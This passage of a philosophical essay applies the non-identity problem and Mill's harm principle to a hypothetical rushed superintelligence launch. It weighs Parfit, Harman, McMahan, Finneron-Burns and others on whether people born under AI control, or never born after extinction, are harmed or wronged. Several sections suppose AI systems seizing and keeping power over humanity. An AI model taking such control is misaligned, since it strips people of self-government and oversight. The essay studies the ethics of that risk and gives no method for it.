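This argument is the non-identity problem with Mill's harm principle added at the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* ranks that problem among the most challenging in population ethics. Premises 1 and 2 only describe the case, and premise 5 is Mill's principle. Anyone who wants to protect Joan under that principle therefore has to dispute premise 3.

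Even if the launch made nobody worse off, it doesn't follow that there was nothing wrong with it. That conclusion needs the further principle that a choice cannot be wrong if we know it will be worse for no one, which Parfit calls "Wrongs Require Victims" and rejects. Someone who thinks that every wrong is a wrong to somebody can instead hold the milder No Complainants Claim, that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone it wrongs. The person wronged need not be worse off, so this claim doesn't rule out a complaint from Joan, who will exist.

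But showing that the launch was wrong is not enough for Mill either. If it was wrong but wronged nobody, a law against it would be legal moralism. The differences between replies to the argument therefore matter. In some, the launch harmed Joan. In others, it wronged her without harming her, or was wrong without wronging anyone.

### Harm without a comparison

Harman (2004) denies premise 3 in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*. On her non-comparative view of harm, an act harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if she would not have existed without it. In one of her examples, the Nazis imprisoned a man in a concentration camp, and the experience deepened his understanding of life so much that his life went better overall. He doesn't wish it had never happened, but the Nazis plainly harmed him. He would have existed without the imprisonment,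 so if Harman is right about him, premise 3 also fails for people whose existence doesn't depend on the act that harms them.

Harman argues that the guards would have acted wrongly even if they had foreseen the good effects and imprisoned the man out of a perverse wish to improve his life. This matters because developers who understand the non-identity problem do know that their launch will not be worse for Joan. If the guards were to blame only because they couldn't have known how things would turn out, their case would not show that these developers act wrongly. Parfit gives an example in which blame does depend on ignorance. A drunk driver causes you to lose a leg, which saves you from conscription and death in a war a year later. The driver is still to blame because he could not have foreseen the war.

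Another defence of the launch is that Joan's existence is a benefit that outweighs any harm that comes with it. Harman replies that if the launch were delayed, different people would exist and enjoy good things similar to those people enjoy after a rushed launch. The benefits roughly cancel, which leaves the harm of rushing to weigh against the drawbacks of waiting.

The philosophers Matthew Hanser and Seana Shiffrin agree with her that a larger benefit does not automatically justify a harm. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious patient because the patient would otherwise suffer something worse. But Joan would not have suffered something worse if the developers had waited, because she would never have existed.

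*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) gives the best objection. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills at forty. Clare will have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have her child and Clare should wait. Yet if Clare conceives now, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So Parfit argues that if Clare acts wrongly, it can't be because she harms her child.

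Harman answers that harm never explains a wrong by itself, because it always matters what reasons the agent had. A surgeon who operates when a pill would have worked does wrong, even though a surgeon who had no pill could make the same cut without doing wrong. Similarly, Sarah's alternative is to have no child, while Clare's is to wait two months. This answer seems sound, and it also fits the AI case. The developers are like Clare because they could have had free descendants by waiting. If the only alternative to AI rule had been human extinction, Harman's view would probably excuse them.

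Joan's case raises a difficulty that radioactive waste does not. Harman's list of harms is mostly bodily, with trauma and deep emotional problems added later, and she measures harm against life in a healthy bodily state. Joan is in perfect health, so counting her as harmed requires a wider standard. *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (Unruh, 2024) discusses a threshold account, on which people suffer harm when they fall below some absolute level. Joan falls below that level if it includes a say in how one is governed, but not if it covers only health and comfort.

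Mill would probably set the threshold high. The child whose birth he called a crime would not have existed if its parents had chosen not to have it, so he can hardly have accepted premise 3. Given his defense of freedom in *On Liberty*, he would plausibly count permanent subjection as a bad condition to be born into.

Feinberg's definition is harder to satisfy because it requires both a setback and a wrong. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) apply his theory to children born with serious diseases and disabilities in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, and conclude that such cases rarely meet its conditions. Joan's case would be even weaker.

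### A weaker complaint

If the launch did harm Joan, the harm may be easier to justify because it left her no worse off. In *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, Woollard imagines that Barney is about to shoot Victor dead and Adam can't stop him. Adam can save a dying woman, but only by doing something that kills Victor first. Woollard thinks Adam may do it. Adam could not justify killing Victor to spare the woman a scraped knee, so the harm to Victor still needs a serious reason. But if Victor were not about to die anyway, Adam could not justify killing him even to save two people.

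Woollard concludes that non-comparative harm is real but easier to justify by benefits to others than comparative harm is. Harman accepts that non-identity makes a harm slightly less serious, but Woollard thinks the difference is larger.

This matters more for AI than for Parfit's energy policy, which brought only a somewhat higher standard of living. More than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and a successful early launch might have saved many of them, a benefit closer to saving a life than to sparing someone a scraped knee. But billions of people would be born under AI control. Woollard's argument also applies only to harm that is a necessary side effect of the benefit. If developers could have produced the same cures with systems too limited to seize power, they could not use the cures to excuse what happened to Joan.

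On a non-comparative account of harm, bringing people into existence in subjection counts as harm to others in Mill's sense, provided that subjection is a bad state. But this case for a restriction is weaker than the case for protecting a child who would have existed anyway.

### Rights that Joan could still hold

An act can violate someone's rights without making her worse off. Harman reports that James Woodward argued in 1986 that future people have a right against others knowingly adopting policies that will kill, injure or poison them, at least when a safer policy is available and no weighty reason justifies the dangerous one.

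In Joan's case, the relevant right would be a right to take part in governing her own society. Appealing to this right suits her case better than appealing to damage, because a dictator who runs a country well still denies his subjects a say they are entitled to, and making them richer than they would have been under a parliament does not excuse that.

Carter warns that an appeal to rights fails if the right is a right not to be harmed and harming means making someone worse off, because this only restates the original problem. A right to self-government avoids this because it doesn't depend on a comparison with another life. Harman objects that Woodward's list of rights is ad hoc. Woodward holds that people have no right against an amputation that saves their lives, but do have a right against nuclear waste without which they would never have existed, and he doesn't explain the difference.

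Parfit replies that people who are glad to be alive might waive the right. Joan might, but being glad to exist is not the same as waiving a right. The camp prisoner, for example, is glad of what he learned but has not waived any right. The developers also can't waive Joan's right for her in advance.

So this reply supports the claim that Joan was wronged without being comparatively harmed. By itself, it doesn't clearly satisfy Mill's harm principle. It works well with Harman's account, because Feinberg's definition of harm requires something like both the bad condition Harman describes and the violated right Woodward describes. A strict reader of Feinberg could still object that a setback has to start from a better condition, and Joan was never in one.

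### Wronging people by taking risks

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by someone affected. Parfit describes a narrow version that lets a person reject a principle only if accepting it would be worse for her. On this version, Joan has no grounds to reject a principle allowing the rush, because she would never have existed without it.

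A broader version is based on what anyone in Joan's position would have reason to object to, whoever that turns out to be. Principles have to guide people who don't know exactly whom their conduct will affect. A pilot who flies drunk wrongs his passengers even if he lands safely and doesn't know who they are. Likewise, anyone living after a launch has reason to object to a serious risk of permanent subjection. On this version, the developers wrong later generations by taking the risk, even if the systems stay under control.

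Contractualism is supposed to concern what people can justify to one another, but Joan has little reason to want a principle that would have prevented her birth. A contractualist could reply that Joan can blame the people who ordered the launch even if she does not regret it, because they showed no proper concern for whoever would come later, including her.

On this account, others can be wronged without being harmed. But if subjection did not damage Joan, the risk of subjection was not what Mill calls a "definite risk of damage," so the contractualist still needs an account like Harman's to bring the case under the harm principle.

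### Duties to whoever comes next

Parfit points out that conceiving now would, in one sense, be worse for Clare's child. "Her child" can mean whichever person will be Clare's child, and that person will live to forty rather than eighty. The claim is false only if "her child" refers to one particular individual.

Some philosophers try to base duties on the first sense. In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) argues against the view that only effects on actual people determine whether an act is right, and he has also defended concern for whoever fills a role. Officials often act on this kind of concern. A school governor who lets the roof decay fails next year's pupils, even though nobody knows yet who they will be. A government might similarly owe something to the people of 2150, whoever they are.

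The weakness of this approach is that the people in a role can be worse off than different people would have been in it, without any individual being worse off. The tallest pupil in a school may be taller this year than last because a taller child has enrolled, even if nobody has grown. In the same way, "the people of 2150" are less free after a rushed launch than the different people who would have lived then after a delay, but no individual has lost any freedom. The approach describes the duties of public office well, but it shows harm to others only if "others" can mean whoever holds a position, and Mill was concerned with individuals.

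### Looking at separate acts

Carter accepts premise 3 but still concludes that later people can be harmed. He imagines three polluters, Andrea, Ben and Clara, and three people who live much later. If all three polluters had stopped, none of the later three would have been born. If Clara alone had stopped, two of them would have been born anyway, into a cleaner world. So Clara harms those two. Andrea and Ben each harm two people in the same way, although as a group the three polluters harm nobody. Carter thinks the sensible response to this paradox is to look at individuals and stop being mesmerised by collectives.

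It helps less with Joan. Suppose one engineer could have fixed the fatal flaw without moving the launch date. With the fix, humanity would have kept control, people would have led different lives from launch day onwards, and Joan would still not have been born ninety years later. In the pollution case, one person's share of the damage can be small enough that mostly the same people are born either way, but a loss of control is too large for that.

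Carter recognizes that a disaster may harm the parents and not the children born because of it, even if both suffer equally. He thinks this hardly matters, because harm to the parents is reason enough to avoid the disaster. But in the pure case the parents accepted the risk. The only people who can still complain are infants and those who would have existed anyway, and Joan is in neither group.

She may have a better complaint about what happens during her life. Each day that the systems keep power, they harm her in the comparative sense, because she is worse off than she would be if they gave it up. The developers could share the blame for this harm because they launched the systems, as Carter's voters share the blame for buried waste, but the launch itself did not make her worse off.

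### Wrong, but to no one

Parfit accepts that the choice is worse for nobody but denies that this makes any moral difference. He compares two medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a treatable condition that disables the child they are carrying. The second would test women before they conceive, and warn those with a temporary condition that would cause the same disability to wait two months. With either programme, 1,000 healthy children would be born each year instead of 1,000 with the disability. The first would achieve this by treating children already conceived, and the second by changing which children are conceived. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile.

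If he is right, the objection to the rushed launch is as strong as if Joan herself could have lived in freedom. The launch is bad because the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived. In his last essay, Parfit put this in terms of benefits to people. The rush gives Joan a good life, but a delay would have given someone else a better one.

Woollard objects that a principle about outcomes can't distinguish causing a disaster from failing to prevent one. She imagines a planet whose people have never polluted, but where a volcano will change the climate in 300 years unless they act now. Acting would cost them about as much as ending pollution would cost us. They have strong reasons to act, but she thinks we would be more to blame for polluting than they would be for doing nothing, because we would be harming our descendants. People who reject the distinction between doing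 and allowing harm will not accept this objection.

Others take a middle position, which Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, on which bad effects count for less when they are worse for no one. Gosseries separates justice from harm, so a policy can be unjust to later generations without harming them. Unruh points out that harm presumably still matters, so if two policies are equally unjust and only one also harms people who would have existed anyway, there is an extra reason against that one. Duties to more distant generations would then be weaker, and a loss of control next year would count for more than an equally complete loss in 2200.

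We can condemn the rushed launch on any of these views, but none identifies a person it harmed, so Mill could not use them to justify a restriction.

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that most people resist: choices like the Risky Policy can make things go much worse, but they are not wrong if they are worse for no one. According to Parfit, Boonin admits it is hard to believe that a society may cause tens of thousands of deaths for a slightly higher standard of living. But he argues that every other solution is even less plausible, and that failing to bring about a much better result is not always wrong. For example, most people think it is not wrong to keep money that could have saved a distant child. David Heyd also doubts that harm to future individuals can explain what is wrong in cases like the Risky Policy.

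Parfit answers with the principle that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would be worse for nobody, would violate no one's rights and would have no other moral flaw. Clare's case meets these conditions if waiting would not make her worse off, but the AI case doesn't, because some living people would die during a delay. So Parfit's principle may refute Boonin's general claim without settling whether the rushed launch is wrong. If Boonin is right, the launch wrongs no one in Joan's position, and any case for restricting it has to rest on other people.

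### Lives not worth living

So far we have assumed that Joan's life is worth living. In a worse outcome, AI systems could keep some people alive in constant pain, or in conditions so bad that never existing would have been no loss to them. On nearly every view above, these people would have a complaint.

Parfit gives the example of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Parfit thinks that whoever causes Sam to exist with such a life harms him, because the suffering is bad for him in itself. This avoids the odd claim that never existing would have been better for Sam, when there would have been no Sam for it to be better for. Someone who keeps premise 3 can also conclude that Sam is harmed, if a life can be worse than nothing for the person who lives it. In that case premise 2 is false of Sam, so the argument used to defend the developers against Joan's complaint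 does not apply to him.

Hare's criticism of counting only actual people applies here too. On that view, if developers rush the launch and Sam is born, his suffering makes the launch wrong. If they hold back, he never exists, and his suffering gave them no reason to hold back. Whether the launch would be wrong then depends on whether they go ahead with it, so the view can't help them decide.

Miserable lives could be rare and still involve many people. If 13 billion people were born under AI control in the first century, and one life in a thousand was not worth living, that would be 13 million people. Some lives would be that bad after a delayed launch too, so only the increase counts against rushing. But anyone who creates a serious risk of such an increase is risking harm to others in Mill's sense, and the consent of everyone alive at the launch does not remove that risk.

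## Decide whether people who would never exist have claims

Joan and Sam would at least exist, so they could complain about what the developers did to them. If a launch kills everyone, nobody like them is ever born. Parfit opens his last essay with a case that isolates this kind of loss. We discover a way to live for a thousand years, but it makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of these people dies. Parfit asks whether this would be bad and whether they would have acted wrongly.

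Parfit's thousand-year case closely resembles the AI gamble. In both, living people want far longer lives (an average of 1,400 years in Bostrom's model), and everyone agrees to give up or risk humanity's future to get them. But in Parfit's case the long lives and the end of history come together, and nobody dies early. In the gamble, success brings long lives and perhaps descendants, while failure kills the living, including infants who never agreed. Parfit's case is therefore a better test of whether people who would never exist have claims, because if the choice wrongs anybody there, it must be them.

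Parfit answers yes to both questions. He thinks our successors could achieve so much over the next million or billion years that things would probably go very much worse without them. His view is compatible with Feinberg's verdict on the pact to stop having children, because an act can be wrong without violating a right. But the harm principle requires a victim, and Parfit's view doesn't provide one.

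### The asymmetry and the missing complainant

Everyone who ever lives is content with the thousand-year choice, so on the No Complainants Claim it wrongs nobody, and anyone who accepts that claim must reject Parfit's second answer. Parfit admits that the claim has considerable force. Wronging is normally something one person does to another, and it is hard to say whom the people who make this choice have wronged.

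The claim also fits a common view about having children, which McMahan (1981) named the Asymmetry in *Problems of Population Theory*. On this view, there is a strong moral reason not to have a child whose life would be worse than no life at all, but at most a fairly weak reason to have a child whose life would be worth living. Few couples who stop at two children, for example, think they have let down a third child they could have had.

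Much of the case for this view goes back to Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson was defending utilitarianism, the theory that morality aims at the general happiness, against the charge that it requires us to have as many happy children as possible. He took the theory to mean that whoever exists should be as happy as possible, which doesn't imply that more people should exist. In his example, the king of Fervia announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, and then annexes a city of extremely happy Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks that people who want a child in order to increase the general happiness make the same mistake. The child is not happier than it was before it was born, and nobody else is happier unless the child affects them.

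He also compares the matter to promising. We ought to keep our promises, but nobody thinks we ought to make as many as we can.

Narveson treats misery differently from happiness because a couple can break the duty not to make anyone suffer only if someone exists who suffers. They can keep it by treating their child well or by having no child. So on his account, a childless couple breaks no duty to the happy child they might have had, but parents who knowingly have a child who will live in constant pain do break one.

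McMahan argued that Narveson was relying on a requirement that there be a complainant. Narveson's stated premise, that coming into existence can't make anyone better or worse off, would also excuse the parents of the miserable child. If a life can be bad for the person who lives it, the complaint requirement explains both halves of the asymmetry, because the miserable child exists and can complain, while the happy child who is never born can't.

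Parfit replies that complaints are only part of morality. If we create people whose lives are worth living, they will have reason to be grateful. He allows that it may matter more to avoid giving people reasons for regret than to give them reasons for gratitude, but he sees this as a difference of degree. His view seems right about morality as a whole, but it doesn't help much with the harm principle, because Mill would not let society use force merely to increase the number of grateful people.

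A strict asymmetry also has the strange consequence of favoring extinction. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) discusses a case of McMahan's in which we could populate a distant planet. Most of its people would have good lives, but the population would be so large that some would certainly have lives not worth living. If misery counts against creating people and happiness doesn't count in favor, we must leave the planet empty. The same reasoning applies on Earth, because some future people will have terrible lives and can complain if humanity survives, whereas extinction leaves no later people to complain.

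Roberts tries to avoid this by looking at one possible person at a time. Each would probably have a good life, so populating the planet is like giving your own child a treatment that will very likely help but might go badly wrong. That makes populating it permissible, but Roberts thinks leaving it empty is also permissible.

McMahan now thinks the strict asymmetry goes too far. In McMahan (2024), *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, he responds to an argument from Christopher Belshaw. If a life would be so bad that we should end it as soon as it began, we have a reason not to start it. By the same reasoning, if we have a reason to save a newborn who will have a good life, we should also have a reason to start such a life. Belshaw avoids this conclusion by denying that death is bad for a newborn, who has no desire to go on living. McMahan rejects that claim and concludes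 that there is some reason to create people who would be well off, though it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off.

The parallel is imperfect because the newborn already exists and will die if nobody saves her. Roberts builds a theory on this difference. She agrees with McMahan that possible people matter for their own sakes, and even thinks that a person who never exists loses something. But she holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. The miserable child's pain therefore counts against having him, while the happy child's missing life doesn't count against the choice not to have her. On this view, people who are never born have no complaint about the thousand-year choice or about extinction caused by AI.

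### What a contractualist can object to

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation
- it would cause existing people to suffer pain or death
- it would involve various psychological traumas

She judges them by Scanlon's contractualism, and argues that only pain or death and psychological trauma count.

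The other two fail because of limits that Scanlon places on reasons for rejecting a principle. As Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, he excludes impersonal values, which rules out an appeal to civilisation for its own sake. He also requires each objection to come from an individual. Finneron-Burns thinks that a possible person can't supply one. If we follow a principle that lets us not create her, she never exists, so she never bears a burden from it. She also has no interest in coming into existence, since she would have to exist to have interests.

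In the pure case, adults have accepted both the risk of death and any dread that goes with it, so they have no complaint. Under Finneron-Burns's theory, the remaining objections come from people who could not accept the risk, above all infants. The thousand-year case removes most of these objections too, because nobody dies early and, if people face the end of history cheerfully, there may be no trauma. A small child given the treatment might later object that she can't have children, but she could object only to the effect on her own life, not on behalf of the children.

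### How existence can benefit someone

Finneron-Burns's argument relies on the assumption that nobody loses anything by not being born. Parfit questions a related assumption, that nobody gains anything by being born. The usual argument for that assumption is that something benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. On this view, existing can't benefit us, because if we had never existed, there would have been no "us" for that to be worse for.

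Parfit rejects the first step. He thinks a good life benefits the person who has it, even if the alternative was that she never existed. Following McMahan, he calls this an existential benefit. The benefit doesn't depend on a comparison, just as a weightlifter's strength depends on the weight he can lift and not on who else is competing. Similarly, having friends is better than having none, but friendship is good because of what it is like in itself.

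The strongest support comes from Sam's case. Parfit argues that if Sam's suffering is bad for him even without comparing it to never existing, we can't deny that a happy life is good for the person who has it merely because never existing would not have been worse. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that Sam's life harms him, but few people would want to.

This is a good argument that existence can be a benefit. It doesn't show that failing to exist is a misfortune, and Parfit agrees that failing to exist could not be bad for anyone. His Wide Principle for comparing outcomes relies only on the benefit. It holds that one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the other would have, even when the two outcomes contain different people. The principle is person-affecting because it concerns what is good for people, but it doesn't require any particular person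 to be worse off.

In the thousand-year case, eight billion people would live for a thousand years instead of eighty, gaining about 7.4 trillion years of life. With 130 million births a year and lives of eighty years, future people would receive the same total after about seven centuries. If humanity would otherwise last longer than that, and the years are equally good, the thousand-year choice benefits people less in total.

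But in Parfit's preferred version, the Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is better in one way if people benefit more in total, and better in another if each person benefits more. He gives more weight to the benefit to each person. He thinks a million people with superb lives would be better than a hundred billion whose lives are barely worth living, even if the larger group has a hundred times the total benefit.

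That gives the thousand-year people a partial defence, because each of them lives more than twelve times as long as their descendants would have. Parfit condemns their choice before he introduces the Dual Principle and doesn't apply the principle to their case. He could still say that a long enough future outweighs the difference in lifespan. Extinction by AI has no such defence, because the people it kills don't get long lives in exchange. It is worse than survival in total and for each person, as long as most lives remain well worth living.

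### Turning a benefit into a claim

Beard and Kaczmarek use Parfit's argument against Finneron-Burns. They accept that a person who never exists bears no burden, but say that burdens are at most half of what matters to people. If someone would be glad to exist, they argue, the interests she would have in that outcome give us a reason to create her. They think that if we ignore those interests, we wrong her by denying her a benefit, even though we don't make her worse off. They find nothing in contractualism that rules this out.

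Their method has one clear advantage. Suppose we decide not to create Sam because his life would be terrible. Sam never exists, so our reason comes from an outcome we have prevented. If Finneron-Burns thinks Sam's suffering would count, she can hardly reject reasons of that kind in general.

The method works less well for complaints. Sam will be there to object if we create him, but if we fail to create a happy person, no one ever has the objection that Beard and Kaczmarek describe. A contractualist can adopt Roberts's rule that people may object only to outcomes in which they exist. This rule allows Sam's objection and excludes the happy person's. It isn't arbitrary, because justifying an act to someone seems to require someone to justify it to.

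Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments can't force a contractualist to change her mind. They hold that contractualists can legitimately deny that possible people have claims, but may also accept that they do. That seems correct, and it means that contractualism by itself doesn't settle whether possible people can object to extinction.

People who would never exist could also have claims if, as some philosophers hold, never existing is equal in value to a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On that view, failing to create a happy person harms her as much as reducing a living person's good life to a neutral one. Finneron-Burns objects that this would make even everyday activities wrong, because they affect which children people conceive, and every child not conceived would have a grievance as serious as a living person's.

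Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this paralysis by ranking claims. A living person's claim to be made better off can take priority over a possible person's claim to exist, and how much priority it gets matters a great deal.

### What it costs to grant these claims

If people have claims to exist, couples who could raise a happy child seem to owe it to that child to have her. Roberts quotes McMahan's statement of the problem from a 2024 paper, *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*. A weak reason to create a well-off person will not explain why avoiding extinction matters as much as many people think, but a strong one will imply a duty to have children far more often than most people would accept.

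The claims also support haste. Suppose a successful superintelligence would let ten times as many people live good lives as would ever live without it. If we add up all possible people's claims and weigh them equally, launching is better than never launching at any extinction risk below 90%, because even an 11% chance of ten times as many lives is worth more than a certainty of the smaller number. So possible people may favour the gamble, though they seemed to be its natural opponents. They would still favour waiting if a delay made the launch much safer, but how long depends on the size of the future, which section 7 covers.

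Strict priority for living people would avoid both results. A couple who don't want a child would lose something by having one, so their claim would come first. So would the claims of living people who don't want to be exposed to a hurried launch. But in the pure case, living people want the gamble, and on Bostrom's main assumptions they stand to gain by it. Strict priority then puts their extra years ahead of the existence of everyone who might come later. People who would never exist would still have claims, but those claims would count only when living people had nothing to lose.

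Perhaps one possible child's claim is too weak to override a couple's wishes, but billions of such claims together override even a strong interest in living longer. This would answer McMahan's dilemma for a single family, but contractualists who follow Scanlon can't use it because they compare individuals' objections one by one. If a couple may refuse a child to avoid the work of raising her, it is hard to see why they may not refuse one to gain nine hundred years of life.

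People who do add up claims face the earlier difficulties on a larger scale. A government might have a duty to encourage bigger families, and developers might have a reason to hurry. Roberts also objects that if you let a two-year-old's life be ruined, you can't make up for it by having twenty happy children, and she asks whether thirty or forty would be enough. Defenders of adding can't give an exact number, but the example shows only that a living child's claim is much stronger than a possible child's, not that a possible child's claim is worth nothing.

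Parfit separates what would be best from what we ought to do. He finds it fairly plausible that we ought sometimes to give smaller benefits to existing people rather than larger benefits to people who might never exist, just as we ought to save our own children rather than a larger number of strangers. This could explain why a couple may stay childless although a happy child would make things go better. But Parfit warns that if every generation favours itself, they may together wreck the Earth. And since he thinks the thousand-year choice is wrong, he must think this permission has a limit, though he doesn't say where it lies.

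Beard and Kaczmarek remark that many people accept the asymmetry partly because they think nobody should have to have a child against their will. This suggests the most promising way to avoid a duty to have children. The parents' freedom would limit what a possible child could demand, however strong her claim was. It gives an AI company no similar protection, because launching a superintelligence is not a decision about one's own body or family. So someone could hold that there is no duty to have children but that there is a serious objection to risking extinction. The reason for haste remains, since a right not to have children has no bearing on how soon developers should launch.

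Even the versions most favourable to the unborn fit badly with Mill's harm principle. Harm in Feinberg's sense requires setting back someone's interests, and a person who never exists has none. The principle would have to be much broader to justify a restriction based on existential claims, which would compel living people to give up something they want in order to benefit people who would otherwise never exist to miss the benefit.

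The table shows whether anyone who is never born could complain if everyone now alive accepted the risk and extinction followed. It leaves out children born between the agreement and the catastrophe, who would have the same complaint as anyone else killed by other people.

| View | Complaint from someone never born? | Reason to have more children for their own sake? | Reason to hasten a technology that allows more lives? |
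|---|---|---|---|
| Narveson: make people happy, with no duty to make happy people | No | No | No |
| Finneron-Burns: only burdens on people who exist count | No | No | No |
| Roberts: a loss counts only where its victim exists | No | No | No |
| McMahan: a weaker asymmetry | Not clearly, but there is some reason to create well-off people | Yes, a weaker one | Yes, a weaker one |
| Parfit: the Wide Principle | No, but extinction is worse because it benefits people less | Yes, though parents may sometimes put existing people first | Yes, if the added risk is small enough |
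| Beard and Kaczmarek, with strict priority for the living | Yes, but any competing claim of the living defeats it | Only if no existing person loses by it | Only if no existing person loses by it |
| Beard and Kaczmarek, with partial priority and claims that add up | Yes, and together the claims could outweigh the wishes of the living | Yes, unless parents' freedom limits it | Yes, if the added risk is small enough |
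| Never existing equals a neutral life | Yes, as strong as a living person's | Yes | Yes, if the added risk is small enough |

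## Consider reasons against extinction that need no future victim

Finneron-Burns and Roberts argue that people who are never born have no complaint about extinction. If they are right, and everyone alive has accepted the risk (leaving infants aside for now), then the dead are the only people on whose behalf anyone can still object.

### What the living might owe the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard imagine that humanity unanimously decides to end itself. This can look permissible under the No Complainants Claim, which requires every wrong to have a victim. They answer that choosing extinction would wrong our forebears, who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

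Their main example is a liver transplant. Jeff needs a new liver, and a stranger, Michael, donates part of his, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael as well as harmed himself.

Kaczmarek and Beard draw a general principle, the Unfinished Business Account, from such cases. Suppose someone does more than duty requires, at great sacrifice to herself, because she reasonably judges that this will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the other person fails to promote that good, he wrongs her. On this account, people now alive are in Jeff's position, and their ancestors are in Michael's.

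Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, criticises Kaczmarek and Beard's claim that people who make sacrifices entrust the beneficiaries with getting as much value from them as possible. She thinks trust requires a prior agreement, and we can't make one with people who died before we were born. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they buy a new kitchen, she thinks they have betrayed no trust. She also finds it unclear what it means to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died to free France in 1944 arguably got what he died for, even if humanity ends in 2040.

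In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray a trust, but may have a good excuse if they desperately want a change in their lives. This kind of trust is only an expectation that people will respond to moral reasons, so it needs no agreement. Kaczmarek and Beard also say that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. What the living owe the soldier depends on how much they can affect the worth of his sacrifice, how heavy a burden this would be, and whether they tend to accept burdens of that sort anyway.

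Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument begs the question by assuming that people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard admit that they assume this, but they don't claim that anyone should create happy people for those people's own sake. On their view, only the dead benefactor has a complaint. They add that many people who would never have been born if war had broken out are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders during a false nuclear alarm.

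This reply seems right. A man who spends his savings planting an orchard for a village can resent villagers who cut it down for fun, even if they owed nobody the apples.

But the principle counts less against the AI gamble than against deliberate self-extinction. If Jeff had died in a risky operation that would probably have given him forty more years, Michael would have little to complain about. Some of the dead might even want the launch. For example, if a doctor caught a fatal disease while looking for its cure, her sacrifice would become far more worthwhile if a superintelligence ended all disease.

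Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that nobody can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than she made herself. On Bostrom's assumptions, if the risk of extinction is 50%, never launching would deprive the average living person of 660 expected years of life, far more than any soldier gave up. One could reply that missing out on years you were only offered is less bad than losing years you already had. Even so, the principle supports a delay much better than a permanent ban, since most people would lose far less from a delay and many would be better off.

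### Whether the dead can be third parties

The dead never accepted the risk, so if living people can harm them, they are third parties in Mill's sense. Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), argues that they can be harmed. To harm someone, on this account, is to thwart something in which she has a stake, whether or not she ever finds out. Feinberg compares three versions of a story about a man who devotes thirty years to building up an institution:

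- It collapses a month before he dies, and his friends hide the news from him.
- It begins to founder a month after he dies, and collapses within a year.
- It collapses after he dies because conspirators break solemn promises to him and spread lies about him.

Few people would deny that the man in the first version is harmed. In the second he loses exactly the same thing and is equally unaware of it, so Feinberg sees no relevant difference. Feinberg adds the third version for readers who still doubt that a dead man can be harmed. In that version someone has broken a promise, and the person wronged can only be the man who received it.

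Most of a person's interests end when she dies, because she has to be there to enjoy the result. Some can survive her, including her interests in her reputation, her family and the causes she worked for. An interest has to rest on a deep and stable desire that she could reasonably hope to fulfil and could do something about. However badly football fans want their team to win, they generally have no such stake in the result unless they have bet on the game.

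By this test, most of our ancestors probably had no stake in the survival of the species. They worked for their children, their village or their country. Bertrand Russell did have a stake, because he campaigned against nuclear weapons into old age and got himself arrested to draw attention to the danger. But he spent a week in prison for his 1961 protest, and under Kaczmarek and Beard's own limit, that sacrifice can't oblige anyone to give up centuries of life.

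Russell's case also lacks the broken promise, because posterity promised him nothing. Extinction would therefore resemble the second version of the story, in which the man suffers a setback but nobody clearly wrongs him. Feinberg's later definition of harm requires both a setback and a wrong. An argument that Russell is a third party must therefore draw on Feinberg for the setback and on Kaczmarek and Beard for the wrong.

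It is also unclear when a dead person is harmed. According to Hauskeller (2017), George Pitcher answers that the victim is the person who was once alive, not the corpse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise considers it more promising to say that the victim incurs the harm while alive than when the later event occurs. Critics object that the living Russell's body and mind would have been no different without the later event. Pitcher thought it less controversial that the dead can be wronged than that they can be harmed, but Mill requires a harm, so showing that they were wronged would not be enough.

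Feinberg seems to have thought that these interests fade. A decade later, he listed defaming the long dead as a plausible example of an evil that wrongs nobody. If he was right, a restriction might protect Petrov, who died in 2017, but would hardly protect people who died in the Black Death. The dead may be third parties, but they are too few, and their claims too weak, to justify much of a restriction.

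### The value of humanity

Extinction might be bad even if it wronged nobody. In *On the Survival of Humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that there would be more happy lives. The other, which Frick defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake.

Many people would think it better for many trillions of happy people to live over a very long period than for the same number to live at once and then die out. The number of happy lives can't explain this preference, because it is the same in both cases. Final value can explain it, because the way to respect a valuable thing is often to preserve it, not to make more of it. Someone who admires the Great Sphinx, for example, wants it to survive but doesn't want a second one.

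Frick's view therefore avoids some of the problems with granting claims to possible people. It allows extinction to be a terrible loss without implying that couples should have as many happy children as they can. It also gives developers no reason to hurry just because a successful launch would allow a larger population.

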